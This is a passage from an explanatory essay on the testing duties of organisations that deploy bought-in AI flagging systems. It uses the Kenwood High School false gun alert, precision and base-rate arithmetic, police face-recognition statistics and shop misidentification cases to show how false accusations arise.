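# Testing duties for organisations that use bought-in AI systems to flag people as suspects

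## Systems that flag people, and who is responsible for them

A flagging system is software whose output marks a particular person as a possible wrongdoer or threat. Shops use such systems against theft, police forces use them to find wanted people, schools use them to look for weapons and cheating, and banks and welfare agencies use them to look for fraud. Most of these organisations buy or license the software from a specialist company, the vendor, and run it on their own customers, pupils or claimants. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people and acts on its output. An alert is any output that leads the deployer's staff to treat someone as a suspect.

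Some alerts are wrong, and the person flagged then has to deal with a deployer that did not build the model and often cannot look inside it. A case from a Maryland school shows how many people can handle an alert before it affects the person flagged.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was waiting with friends after football practice and eating a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras send video to Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that searches for objects resembling firearms. At 7:04 p.m. the system raised an alert. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), two district safety officials and a school-safety official from the county police had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7:06.

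Although the alert had been cancelled, the school's principal reported it at 7:17 to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet and no gun. Early coverage described one handcuffed pupil. Four pupils have since sued, and their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law say in *Omnilert* that police forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

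Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner's account of its findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone who zooms in on a phone can easily miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

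People still disagree about what triggered the software. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the pupil's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly past the fingers near hip level. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert cited its privacy policy and did not release the image, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against it.

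### The chain from model to action

At Kenwood, no single organisation controlled the whole chain from the model, through the deployer's settings, the camera, the alert and the human check, to the police response.

Omnilert built the model and describes how it works in *AI Gun Detection Technology*. The software scans the footage for a human body and, at the same time, for firearms close to that body, while filtering out harmless objects as likely false positives. It then tracks the body and gun across successive frames to assess whether the person is brandishing the weapon. A school district has no say in how the model was trained.

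The district controls many of the settings, including who receives alerts. In Baltimore County, alerts go to principals, safety assistants and the central security office. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to the district's security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. Under that arrangement, the model would still have made the same mistake at Kenwood, but the principal would not have had an alert to pass on.

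Omnilert's software runs on surveillance cameras that the district already owns, more than 7,000 by the district's count and 9,500 by the inspector general's. Nobody installed the cameras to detect guns, and their height, angle and lighting affect what the model can pick out.

An alert's form depends partly on the vendor's design and partly on the customer's choices. Baltimore County staff could receive alerts by text message or in Omnilert's app, and the format turned out to matter. The inspector general recommended the app so that everyone would see an alert and its status in the same form.

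The next step is the human check, which deployers often describe as their own even though another organisation may carry it out. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* offers customers a choice of checkers: Omnilert's monitoring centres, the customer's security control room, designated members of the customer's staff, or an outside monitoring firm. Baltimore County outsourced the review to Omnilert, as Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reported when the contract began. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, puts the cost of the monitoring service at $560,000 a year. Two sets of people therefore reviewed the Kenwood image. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded it because they thought it closely resembled a gun, and the district's safety staff then cancelled the alert because they saw no weapon. The district's public description of the process mentions only its own staff.

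According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 warranted a police response. If the two figures cover the same detections, fewer than one detection in 2,500 led to a justified call to the police. As Matthews points out, the software was not wrong in all the other cases, since some of the objects were replica weapons or deserved a closer look.

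The last step is action against a person. At Kenwood this was the responsibility of the police, who had neither bought nor built the system. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that officers at the scene came to doubt the alert. The department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

When several parties handle an alert, each can say that its own part worked. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) reports Omnilert's regrets and its statement to CNN that "the process functioned as intended". The district had cancelled the alert within two minutes, and the police had acted on a report of an armed person. In a complaint filed on 17 November 2026, however, the pupils blame Omnilert, the county, the board of education, and individual school and police officials. They accuse Omnilert of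 negligence in its detection services. The court has not yet tested these allegations. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, sees the open issue as whether a vendor can be held responsible for a false alarm at all.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Each time a flagging system checks someone, one of four things happens. For a gun detector they are:

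| | The person has a gun | The person has no gun |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alert |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The product that gave the false alert at Kenwood is also the subject of a Tennessee lawsuit over an alleged miss. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow pupil, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. A pupil injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system, alleging that the detector was running but failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. According to Matthews, the complaint says that Omnilert did not properly disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit the system. No court has established those claims either.

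Most systems compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a set level, called the threshold. The Kenwood complaint alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. Some vendors let the customer change the threshold and others fix it themselves, so a deployer needs to find out which kind of system it has bought.

Raising the threshold gives fewer false alerts and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose a bag of crisps scores 90 and a real pistol, half hidden by a sleeve, scores 80. With the threshold at 75, the system flags both. At 85 it flags the crisps and misses the pistol, and at 95 it flags neither. No threshold gets both right, because the model scores the crisps above the pistol. Correcting that order would take a better model or a better picture.

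The choice of threshold therefore depends on which mistake one would rather make. In a statement that appears in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026), Omnilert apologised to the four pupils and said that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That is a defensible position for a school, but it means that the system will produce false alerts by design, and the consequences then depend on how people respond to them. Since hardly anyone who walks past a school camera is carrying a gun, most alerts can be false even when the system rarely errs about any one person.

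To sort results into the four outcomes, an organisation must also decide what counts as correct. Stoddard said that Charles County had had no false positives, but he also described tracing pupils the system had flagged and contacting their parents if they had been playing with toy weapons. An alert for a toy pistol is correct if the system is meant to find objects shaped like guns, and false if it is meant to find people who might shoot. Two districts with identical software and identical alerts could report very different error rates just because they defined a correct alert differently.

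### Four kinds of flagging system

Some systems, such as gun detection, look for an object or a behaviour in front of the camera at the time. Somebody can usually check a flag within minutes by searching a bag or a pocket, although the search may itself harm the person flagged.

Identity-matching software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist, a stored list of people the deployer wants to find. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for instance, used face recognition to pick out customers it had listed as suspected shoplifters. Such a system can fail by matching the wrong person, or by correctly matching someone who should never have been on the list.

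Some systems flag people by giving them a risk score, without using a camera and often without a single incident to investigate. A bank's anti-money-laundering software, for example, scores customers and payments by how closely they fit patterns the bank associates with crime, such as a run of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. A high score means only that the activity looks unusual or resembles past cases, and an investigator may need weeks to find out whether there was a crime. Welfare agencies use similar scores to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud.

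The remaining kind of system flags students for suspected cheating in written work or exams. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks to schools and universities, also offers a detector that estimates how much of an essay came from an AI system. Other vendors sell exam-monitoring software that flags candidates who keep looking away from the screen. A student accused of having a chatbot write her essay cannot disprove it as conclusively as a pupil accused of carrying a gun, who can turn out his pockets.

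### What the deployer knows and what the vendor knows

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes the two roles in much the same way. It calls a developer that puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system under its own authority the "deployer".

In all four kinds of system, the accused person usually deals with the deployer. The deployer owns the premises or holds the account, and can search someone, turn a customer away, stop a payment or fail a student. The vendor has no relationship with the accused person and may never learn their name. Even where the vendor's staff check the images, as at Kenwood, they do so remotely and pass the decision on.

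The vendor has most of the technical knowledge. It knows what data it trained the model on, how the model performed in the company's own tests and which objects it tends to misidentify. It can also compare results across customers. Omnilert says its technology is in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, so it can see patterns of error that no single district could. Vendors commonly treat such information as a trade secret.

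The question of racial bias at Kenwood shows that a deployer lacks counts of the system's errors by group. Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general concluded that the system "did not show any bias", and The Banner's report explains that the software looks at a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. But software designed this way could still mistake a harmless object for a gun more often when the hand holding it is dark-skinned. Checking for this would require error counts by group.

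The deployer, unlike the vendor, knows the building and the people in it and, most importantly, can find out the outcome of an alert. But it has to keep records. Baltimore County told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that school districts test whether a system works as advertised before they buy it, and that they monitor its errors afterwards. Any deployer still needs to know how often the alerts will be wrong, and what regulators, courts and legislatures require it to test, monitor and disclose. It also needs to know whether it can do those things properly when the vendor will not let it inspect the model.

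## Why most alerts can be wrong even when the error rate is low

A deployer cannot work out from a vendor's error rate alone what share of its alerts will be wrong, because that share also depends on how rare wanted people are among those who pass the camera.

### From an error rate to precision

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all people checked who really are what the system looks for. The sensitivity, s, is the share of those people who trigger an alert, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people who trigger one. Out of everyone who passes, then, a fraction bs are wanted people who set off an alert, and a fraction (1 − b)f are innocent people who do. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, follows directly:

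precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a shop checks every customer against a watchlist of suspected shoplifters. The shop gets 10,000 customer visits a week, five of them from people on the list. The system has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

| | Visits a week | Share that trigger an alert | Alerts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
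| Everyone else | 9,995 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The shop gets about 14.5 alerts a week and 4.5 of them are correct, so precision is 31 percent. More than two thirds of the alerts are for innocent customers, even though the system does not flag 999 of every 1,000 innocent customers.

A more sensitive system would hardly help. Even if it caught all five listed visitors, precision would rise only to 33 percent, because the ten false alerts would remain. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more. For correct alerts to outnumber false ones, the shop needs fewer than 4.5 false alerts in 9,995 innocent visits, a false positive rate below about 1 in 2,200. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the rate has to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

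The base rate has just as strong an effect. If listed people came in once a week instead of five times, the same software would give 0.9 correct alerts for every ten false ones, a precision of 8 percent. Two branches of one chain could therefore run the same software with very different precision, and no vendor can promise a precision without knowing what share of a branch's visitors are on the list.

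People tend to overlook the base rate even when they are told it, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a blood test that never misses the disease but wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy people. If doctors test 1,000 people at random, they can expect one true positive and about ten false ones, so a person who tests positive has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill.

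Vendors can make the problem harder to see by advertising a single "accuracy" figure. Facewatch, which supplies face recognition to British shops, claims 99.98 percent. The computer scientist Alan Dix, in *Facial recognition*, estimated that shoplifting occurs on about 1 shop visit in 10,000. A system that never raised an alert would therefore be right 99.99 percent of the time, which is better than Facewatch's figure. If 99.98 percent held equally for shoplifters and for everyone else, 10,000 visits would produce one correct alert and about two false ones. (Dix gives the ratio as one to one, apparently by mistake.) Dix's base rate is only a stand-in, since a watchlist system looks for people already on the list, who may come in without stealing anything, but this doesn't change the point about accuracy. Dix suspects that the 99.98 percent comes from a set of photographs with perhaps equal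 numbers of shoplifters and others, a very different mix from the people who walk into a shop.

### Longer watchlists bring more false alerts

In face recognition, the false positive rate increases with the length of the watchlist, because every comparison with a face on the list is another chance of a false match.

Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison, and the list holds 10,000 faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches none of the faces is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.99, so roughly 1 innocent passer-by in 100 triggers an alert. In the shop above, that would mean 100 false alerts a week and a precision of about 4 percent. The vendor could still truthfully advertise a one-in-a-million error rate. A list of 1,000 faces would bring f back to the original 1 in 1,000.

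Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, uses the same scaling. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a study for British police, tested the software against 180,000 police photographs and used the results to estimate its performance with lists of a more realistic size. At a threshold that some forces have used, the false positive rate was about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. Both figures equate to roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Sensitivity was 89 percent for both lists. A force that cuts its list to a tenth of its size can therefore expect about 90 percent fewer false alerts, with no loss of accuracy in spotting the people who remain on it.

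The comparisons are not fully independent, however. They all use the same picture of the passer-by, so if it is blurred, or shows a face that resembles many others, a false match becomes more likely across the whole list. Watchlists also contain several pictures of the same person. The laboratory's 180,000 photographs showed only about 116,000 people, and someone who resembles one picture of a man will probably resemble his others. A list of mostly young men will also produce more near-matches for young men than for elderly women.

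When errors cluster like this, the average number of false matches stays the same (10,000 comparisons at one in a million still make one per hundred passers-by), but fewer people account for them. The share of innocent people who trigger an alert is then at most 1 in 100, and some of those people match several entries. The laboratory's test indicates how strong the clustering can be. Researchers asked 401 volunteers to walk past the cameras ten times each, and only three triggered any false alert at the main threshold, even with the full list of 180,000 images. If everyone completed the ten walks, the overall rate implies about seven false alerts, so the software must have flagged at least one of the three repeatedly.

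### Errors per face and errors per alert

The false positive rate is very nearly the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong is the number of false alerts divided by the total number of alerts, and it can be thousands of times higher.

Police and their critics have disagreed for years about how to measure these errors. In *Facial recognition*, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley discussed early trials by London's Metropolitan Police in which the system produced 42 matches, of which officers confirmed eight. Newspapers reported that four out of five people identified were innocent, while the police divided the errors by the number of people scanned and reported an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. Lumley pointed out that by the police's measure, not using face recognition at all would have an even lower error rate.

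The Western Australia Police Force's trial from June to October 2026 shows the same gap. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 percent of faces scanned, but the nine errors were 3.1 percent of alerts. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives both rates.

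Both figures are correct. Someone who wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged when walking past the van needs the per-face figure. An officer who has just received an alert, or a person trying to convince that officer it is mistaken, needs the share of alerts that are wrong. The per-face figure is a poor guide to that share. If a force starts scanning crowds in which hardly anyone is wanted, the per-face figure stays about the same while the share of alerts that are wrong goes up.

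The Metropolitan Police (the Met) usually quotes errors per face scanned. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. The "False Alert Rate" in its public log of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), is also calculated per face. On 3 August 2026, officers on Cricklewood Broadway scanned about 3,500 faces and received six alerts, one of them false. The log lists the false alert rate as 0.028 percent, although one in six alerts was false. The Met publishes all the counts, so anyone can work out the share of alerts that were false.

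Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, objected that most people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. That can be true even when nearly every match is correct. In Western Australia, 292 alerts led to only 122 arrests, but another 146 alerts identified registered sex offenders, whom the police had put on the list to check on them. The group's objection is about who belongs on a watchlist, and its figure is weak evidence of how often the software picks the wrong person.

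### What police have found on the street

In live deployments, the share of alerts that are wrong ranges from almost all to almost none. Scientific American reports that Welsh police scanned about 170,000 fans at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff and got 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false.

British Transport Police had a much lower error rate per face but even worse precision in a six-month trial at London railway stations, where it scanned more than 500,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. That match was the trial's only alert, according to *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета based on reporting by The Guardian. Equipment and officers for the trial's 18 stages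 cost £320,786.

The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, reports few false alerts. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) lists more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. Officers arrested none of those ten. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99 percent of alerts were correct. South West Londoner calculated from the force's deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025.

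The Met's newer log supports the same conclusion. Its entries from 6 January to 7 September 2026 total about 4.07 million faces and 2,435 alerts, 13 of them confirmed as false. The force also counts about 40 alerts as true without having confirmed them. Even if all of these were wrong, about 98 percent of the alerts were right.

Essex Police, a smaller force, had a similar experience with different software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports one false alert out of 61.

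| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts | Correct alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | about 170,000 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 1 in 74 | 93% | 1 in 980 |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1.6% | 1 in 6,400 |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | below 1 in 500,000 | 100% | none |
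| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% | 1 in 4,900 |
| Met, January–September 2026 | about 4.07 million | 2,435 | 13 | 1 in 313,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 1,700 |

British Transport Police had the lowest error rate per face in the table, and its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate precision from. The absence of correct alerts is more informative, because at the Met's rate half a million faces would have produced about 300 correct alerts. Either hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the cameras or the system missed them, and the counts do not show which. Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance quoted in Российская газета, stressed that many things have to be right, including the place, the time of day, the make-up of the watchlist and the likelihood that particular people will be there. In *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition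 (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, British Transport Police nonetheless announced that it would extend the trial.

Cardiff's false positive rate was about 4,000 times higher than that of the Met's 2026 deployments, which can explain why nearly all of Cardiff's alerts were false. A shortage of wanted people cannot explain it, because correct alerts were more common per face in Cardiff. The two forces used different lists and settings nine years apart, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better software. But it does show that low precision is avoidable at a low base rate if the false positive rate is low enough.

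Western Australia's result suggests that the length of a watchlist alone is not enough to predict the false positive rate. The force's rate was about twice the Met's, although its watchlist held less than half as many images as the Met's usual list. The watchlist covered about 8,000 people, according to AAP's *AI-assisted face-scanning tech nabbing wanted people*. The force also planned to use the same algorithm as the Met, made by the Japanese company NEC. Thresholds, cameras, lighting and the quality of the police photographs could all have contributed to the difference.

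Most alerts can be false even when the system isn't a bad one. The National Physical Laboratory notes that guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At 1 in 1,000, the rate in the shop example, the Met would have had about 4,000 false alerts in 2026 alongside its 2,400 correct ones. The Home Office aimed for the same 0.1 percent in an immigration trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no incorrect alerts, though the target would have allowed seven or eight. A deployer that cares about precision has to set a target for it, because a limit on errors per face can leave precision very low.

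Outsiders need counts to check any of this. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, complained that police forces publish too little audited data from live trials for anyone to know their real error rates. Western Australia has since published its totals, though its formal evaluation will be internal. Partway through the trial, RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) reported police figures of more than 900,000 faces, 209 alerts and 79 arrests, and cautioned that they might not give a complete picture. Neither error rate can be calculated from these figures, because they don't include a count of false alerts.

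### Is an alert only a lead?

Defenders of these systems can reply that low precision isn't a serious problem, because an alert only tells someone where to look. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) describes alerts as "lines of enquiries", and the force's public guidance says that an alert alone does not justify an arrest or the use of police powers. A detective would gladly take a tip that was right 31 percent of the time. Scientific American makes a similar point about fire alarms, which people tolerate even though most are false, because each one causes them little trouble.

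Acting on alerts that are often wrong can be justified when the follow-up is discreet and takes little effort. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct alert, H the harm of acting on a false one, and precision the share of alerts that are correct. Acting on alerts does more good than harm, on average, when precision × B is greater than (1 − precision) × H. At a precision of 31 percent, B has to be more than about 2.2 times H. This condition is easy to meet if a detective only looks up an address and moves on, because a false alert then does almost no harm. It is harder to meet if a guard puts a customer out of the shop in front of the neighbours, because a false alert then does considerable harm and a correct one may only prevent the theft of a few groceries.

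So the argument depends on what staff do with the lead. The Met says that officers did not stop four of the ten people its system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. But South West Londoner describes an earlier case in which officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Shops are in a worse position than the police because a guard usually has no power to establish who a customer is. Dix cites cases, first reported in The Guardian, in which misidentified shoppers had to leave a store and then went through long, complicated procedures to clear their names, and some got gift vouchers.

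Lumley also points out that medicine accepts screening tests with worse error rates than early police face recognition, but patients agree to the screening and to whatever follows a positive result. People who walk past a camera van have agreed to neither. Calling the alert a lead does not change who is harmed when it is wrong, and whether a human check reliably catches the mistakes has to be tested.

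### Choosing where to look

Another reply is that police do not scan people at random. They deploy where they expect to find suspects, or look for a particular person, so the base rate should be higher than in the general population. Scientific American describes a parallel in medicine, where doctors usually order a test because a patient has symptoms. The disease is far more common among people with a distinctive rash and a high fever than among the general public, so a positive result for them is much more likely to be correct.

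Location affects the share of alerts that are correct, even when the error rate is the same. On 13 May 2026 the Met scanned about 7,200 faces at Lewisham's clock tower and got 15 alerts, all correct, or one for every 480 faces. On 6 August it scanned about 28,000 faces near Leicester Square and got a single correct alert. If the false positive rate had been 1 in 1,000 in both places, about 68 percent of the Lewisham alerts would have been correct, compared with about 3 percent of those at Leicester Square.

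However, the base rate is low even in well-chosen locations. The Met labels nearly all its deployments "Crime Hotspot", and across all of them it got only one correct alert for every 1,700 faces. The true base rate is somewhat higher, since nobody counts the wanted people the cameras miss. The force's precision comes mainly from its very low false positive rate. At 1 false alert per 313,000 faces, even the Leicester Square deployment would have an expected precision of about 92 percent.

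A search for one known suspect can be precise even when the base rate is very low. Suppose the police think there is an even chance that a particular man will be among 10,000 people at a concert, and they load only his picture. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, they can expect 0.45 correct alerts. At one false match in a million comparisons, they can expect 0.01 false alerts, so precision is about 98 percent. It is this high because the list has only one face on it, even though the base rate is 1 in 20,000, a tenth of the shop's. If officers added another 9,999 faces, they could expect about 100 false alerts, and precision would fall sharply unless the extra names also produced a great many correct ones.

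A shop is less able to use either method. It cannot choose who comes in, and if it adds every new suspect to its list and never removes the old ones, its false positive rate will rise even if the software does not change.

### Who gets the false alerts

An average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly the errors can be spread among customers. Suppose the shop's 10,000 weekly visits come from 2,000 regulars who each come five times a week. If false alerts occur at random, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per visit, a regular who visits 250 times a year has a 22 percent chance of at least one false alert in that time. Over the year, more than 400 innocent customers would have an awkward encounter with a guard, most of them only once.

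Now suppose that all the errors come from two customers who look like people on the watchlist, and that each triggers an alert on every visit. The shop still gets ten false alerts a week, so its false positive rate and precision are the same as before. But two people now face an accusation every time they shop, while the other 1,998 never notice the system. Reality will lie somewhere between these cases. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, three volunteers produced all the false alerts, which suggests that it can be much closer to the second. A low average error rate doesn't protect such people, who will keep triggering alerts for as long as the similar face stays on the list. If several shops share the list, they will trigger alerts in each one.

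A person's risk of a false alert also depends on how often the police deploy cameras where that person walks. By the end of August 2026, the Met had deployed face recognition 25 times that year on North End, a shopping street in Croydon, and once outside Richmond station. At the Met's average false positive rate, someone who walked past once during each of the 25 Croydon deployments would have had only about a 1 in 12,500 chance of a false alert. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per pass, that chance would have been about 1 in 40.

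Alerts are even less reliable for groups with a higher false positive rate. Say that one ethnic group makes 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly visits and has four times the false positive rate of everyone else. If the overall rate is still 0.1 percent, the group's rate is 0.25 percent and everyone else's is 0.0625 percent. The group then accounts for five of the ten weekly false alerts, although it makes only a fifth of the visits. If people on the watchlist are spread evenly, the group makes one of the five visits by listed people, and precision is about 15 percent for its members against 42 percent for other customers. A guard who has learned that roughly one alert in three is correct will be far too suspicious of the group's members when the system flags them.

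Differences between groups are hard to establish from live use when there are few false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people whom the Met's system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The force says this imbalance is not statistically significant in so small a sample. The more precise a system is, the longer its deployer has to wait for enough false alerts to tell whether they fall more heavily on one group.

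## Whether a human check prevents a false accusation

The example shop's system flags ten innocent customers each week, but guards need not confront them all, because a customer is accused only if a member of staff acts on the alert. Facewatch says every alert is "intended to be reviewed before any action is taken", according to Asian Trader, a British magazine for shopkeepers. A careful reviewer can stop a false alert from leading to an accusation. But staff can also accuse an innocent person when the software has matched the right face, and this has happened to several British shoppers.

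### Four routes to a false accusation

The most obvious route is a false alert that staff believe, as when Met officers held Thompson despite his identity documents.

Staff can also confront the wrong person after a correct alert. In February 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in Elephant and Castle, south London, made a customer named Warren Rajah leave. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that Facewatch had detected a known offender entering the shop, but that its staff had approached someone else. Facewatch also blamed human error in the store, and said that Rajah was not in its database and had not triggered an alert. The Independent reported that Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photo of himself to find this out. Sainsbury's apologised to him. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* describes a second case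 in August 2026, involving a customer named Arnold, which Facewatch again blamed on human error.

Sometimes the software correctly matches a person who should never have been on the watchlist. On 29 April 2025, a member of staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, in front of other customers that he was a thief and was barred. The shop believed he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, but when staff went back to the recording, they found that he had paid. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* attributes the accusation to human error rather than a false alert, and says that B&M offered him a £25 voucher. Big Brother Watch's *Shoppers turned into "walking barcodes" by supermarket surveillance* (2025) says that someone had put Long on a watchlist for a theft he did not commit. Shipton's *Information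 Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has since opened an investigation into B&M.

Finally, a false accusation can happen when people treat a lead as proof. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles away after a face search wrongly picked him out. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that officers took him into custody even though he offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The software was wrong here too, but that evidence could have exposed the mistake.

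| Route | Did the software match the right face? | What could have prevented the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | No | A reviewer who sees that the two faces differ |
| Wrong person approached | Yes | Comparing the customer with the picture in the alert before speaking |
| Person wrongly listed | Yes | Checking the evidence before adding the face to the list |
| Lead treated as proof | Often not | Evidence that does not depend on the face |

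A human check usually means comparing the two pictures. That would not have helped Long, because both pictures were of him and even a perfect reviewer would have confirmed the match.

The person accused usually can't tell which of these things has happened. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes a couple at a Budgens shop, where staff accused the woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before and ordered her out, though the couple had not been there for months. The cause could be a false alert, a mix-up in the aisle or a bad entry on the list, and each needs a different remedy. Another shopper, Clayton, phoned and emailed Facewatch but got no answer. According to Novara Media's *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*, he learned that he had been wrongly linked to a shoplifting incident only after making a subject access request, a legal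 demand to see the data an organisation holds about a person.

### What a duty on the software alone would miss

The companies may well be right that the Rajah and Long cases were human errors, as nothing in the published accounts points to a false match. If so, a legal duty to test only the software would not have helped either man. Even if Sainsbury's and B&M had tested Facewatch's product thoroughly, found it excellent and published the results, their staff would still have accused Rajah and Long.

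The precision figures in the shop example have the same problem, because an alert counts as correct whenever the person is on the list. If one in ten people on the list did nothing wrong, and they visit as often as the rest, 0.45 of the 4.5 "correct" alerts a week point to an innocent person. Perfect software would remove all ten false alerts, but it would flag the wrongly listed customers on every visit instead of nine visits in ten, so they would be accused slightly more often.

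Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said that mistakes of this kind were "extremely rare". He may be right, but the company's advertised accuracy of 99.98 percent is not evidence for his claim, because an accuracy rate for face matching does not include these mistakes. Testing the claim would require knowing how many people staff approached after an alert and how many of them were innocent, for whatever reason.

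Shops can fairly reply that guards accused the wrong people long before they had face recognition. A guard working from memory or a blurry printout may do worse than one working from an alert. A handful of bad cases can't settle which is better; that would require counting wrongful approaches before and after the system was introduced. However, according to Sainsbury's, its staff in the Rajah case went looking for an offender because the system had reported one. Rajah told Eastern Eye that the technology still depends on people, however good it is, and that untrained people will end up hurting the innocent. A duty that applied to the whole process, from adding a face to the list to approaching a customer, would cover his case.

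### How much a reviewer can improve precision

The argument for human review is that people and software make different mistakes. A guard may not confuse two faces that the software confuses, and can also see that a customer is ten years younger or a head shorter than the suspect. Review clearly works for some systems. At Kenwood, for example, district staff rightly cancelled the alert, although that did not protect the pupils.

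The effect of a review depends on the shares of correct and false alerts that the reviewer passes. Suppose a reviewer in the example shop passes 95 percent of correct alerts and 30 percent of false ones.

| | Alerts a week | Share passed | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.5 | 95% | about 4.3 |
| False | about 10 | 30% | about 3.0 |

Precision rises from 31 to about 59 percent. Seven fewer innocent customers a week face an accusation, and the shop loses hardly any correct alerts. However, three innocent customers a week still face one, or more than 150 a year.

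The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the number of correct alerts for each false one. Review multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of correct alerts passed / share of false alerts passed)

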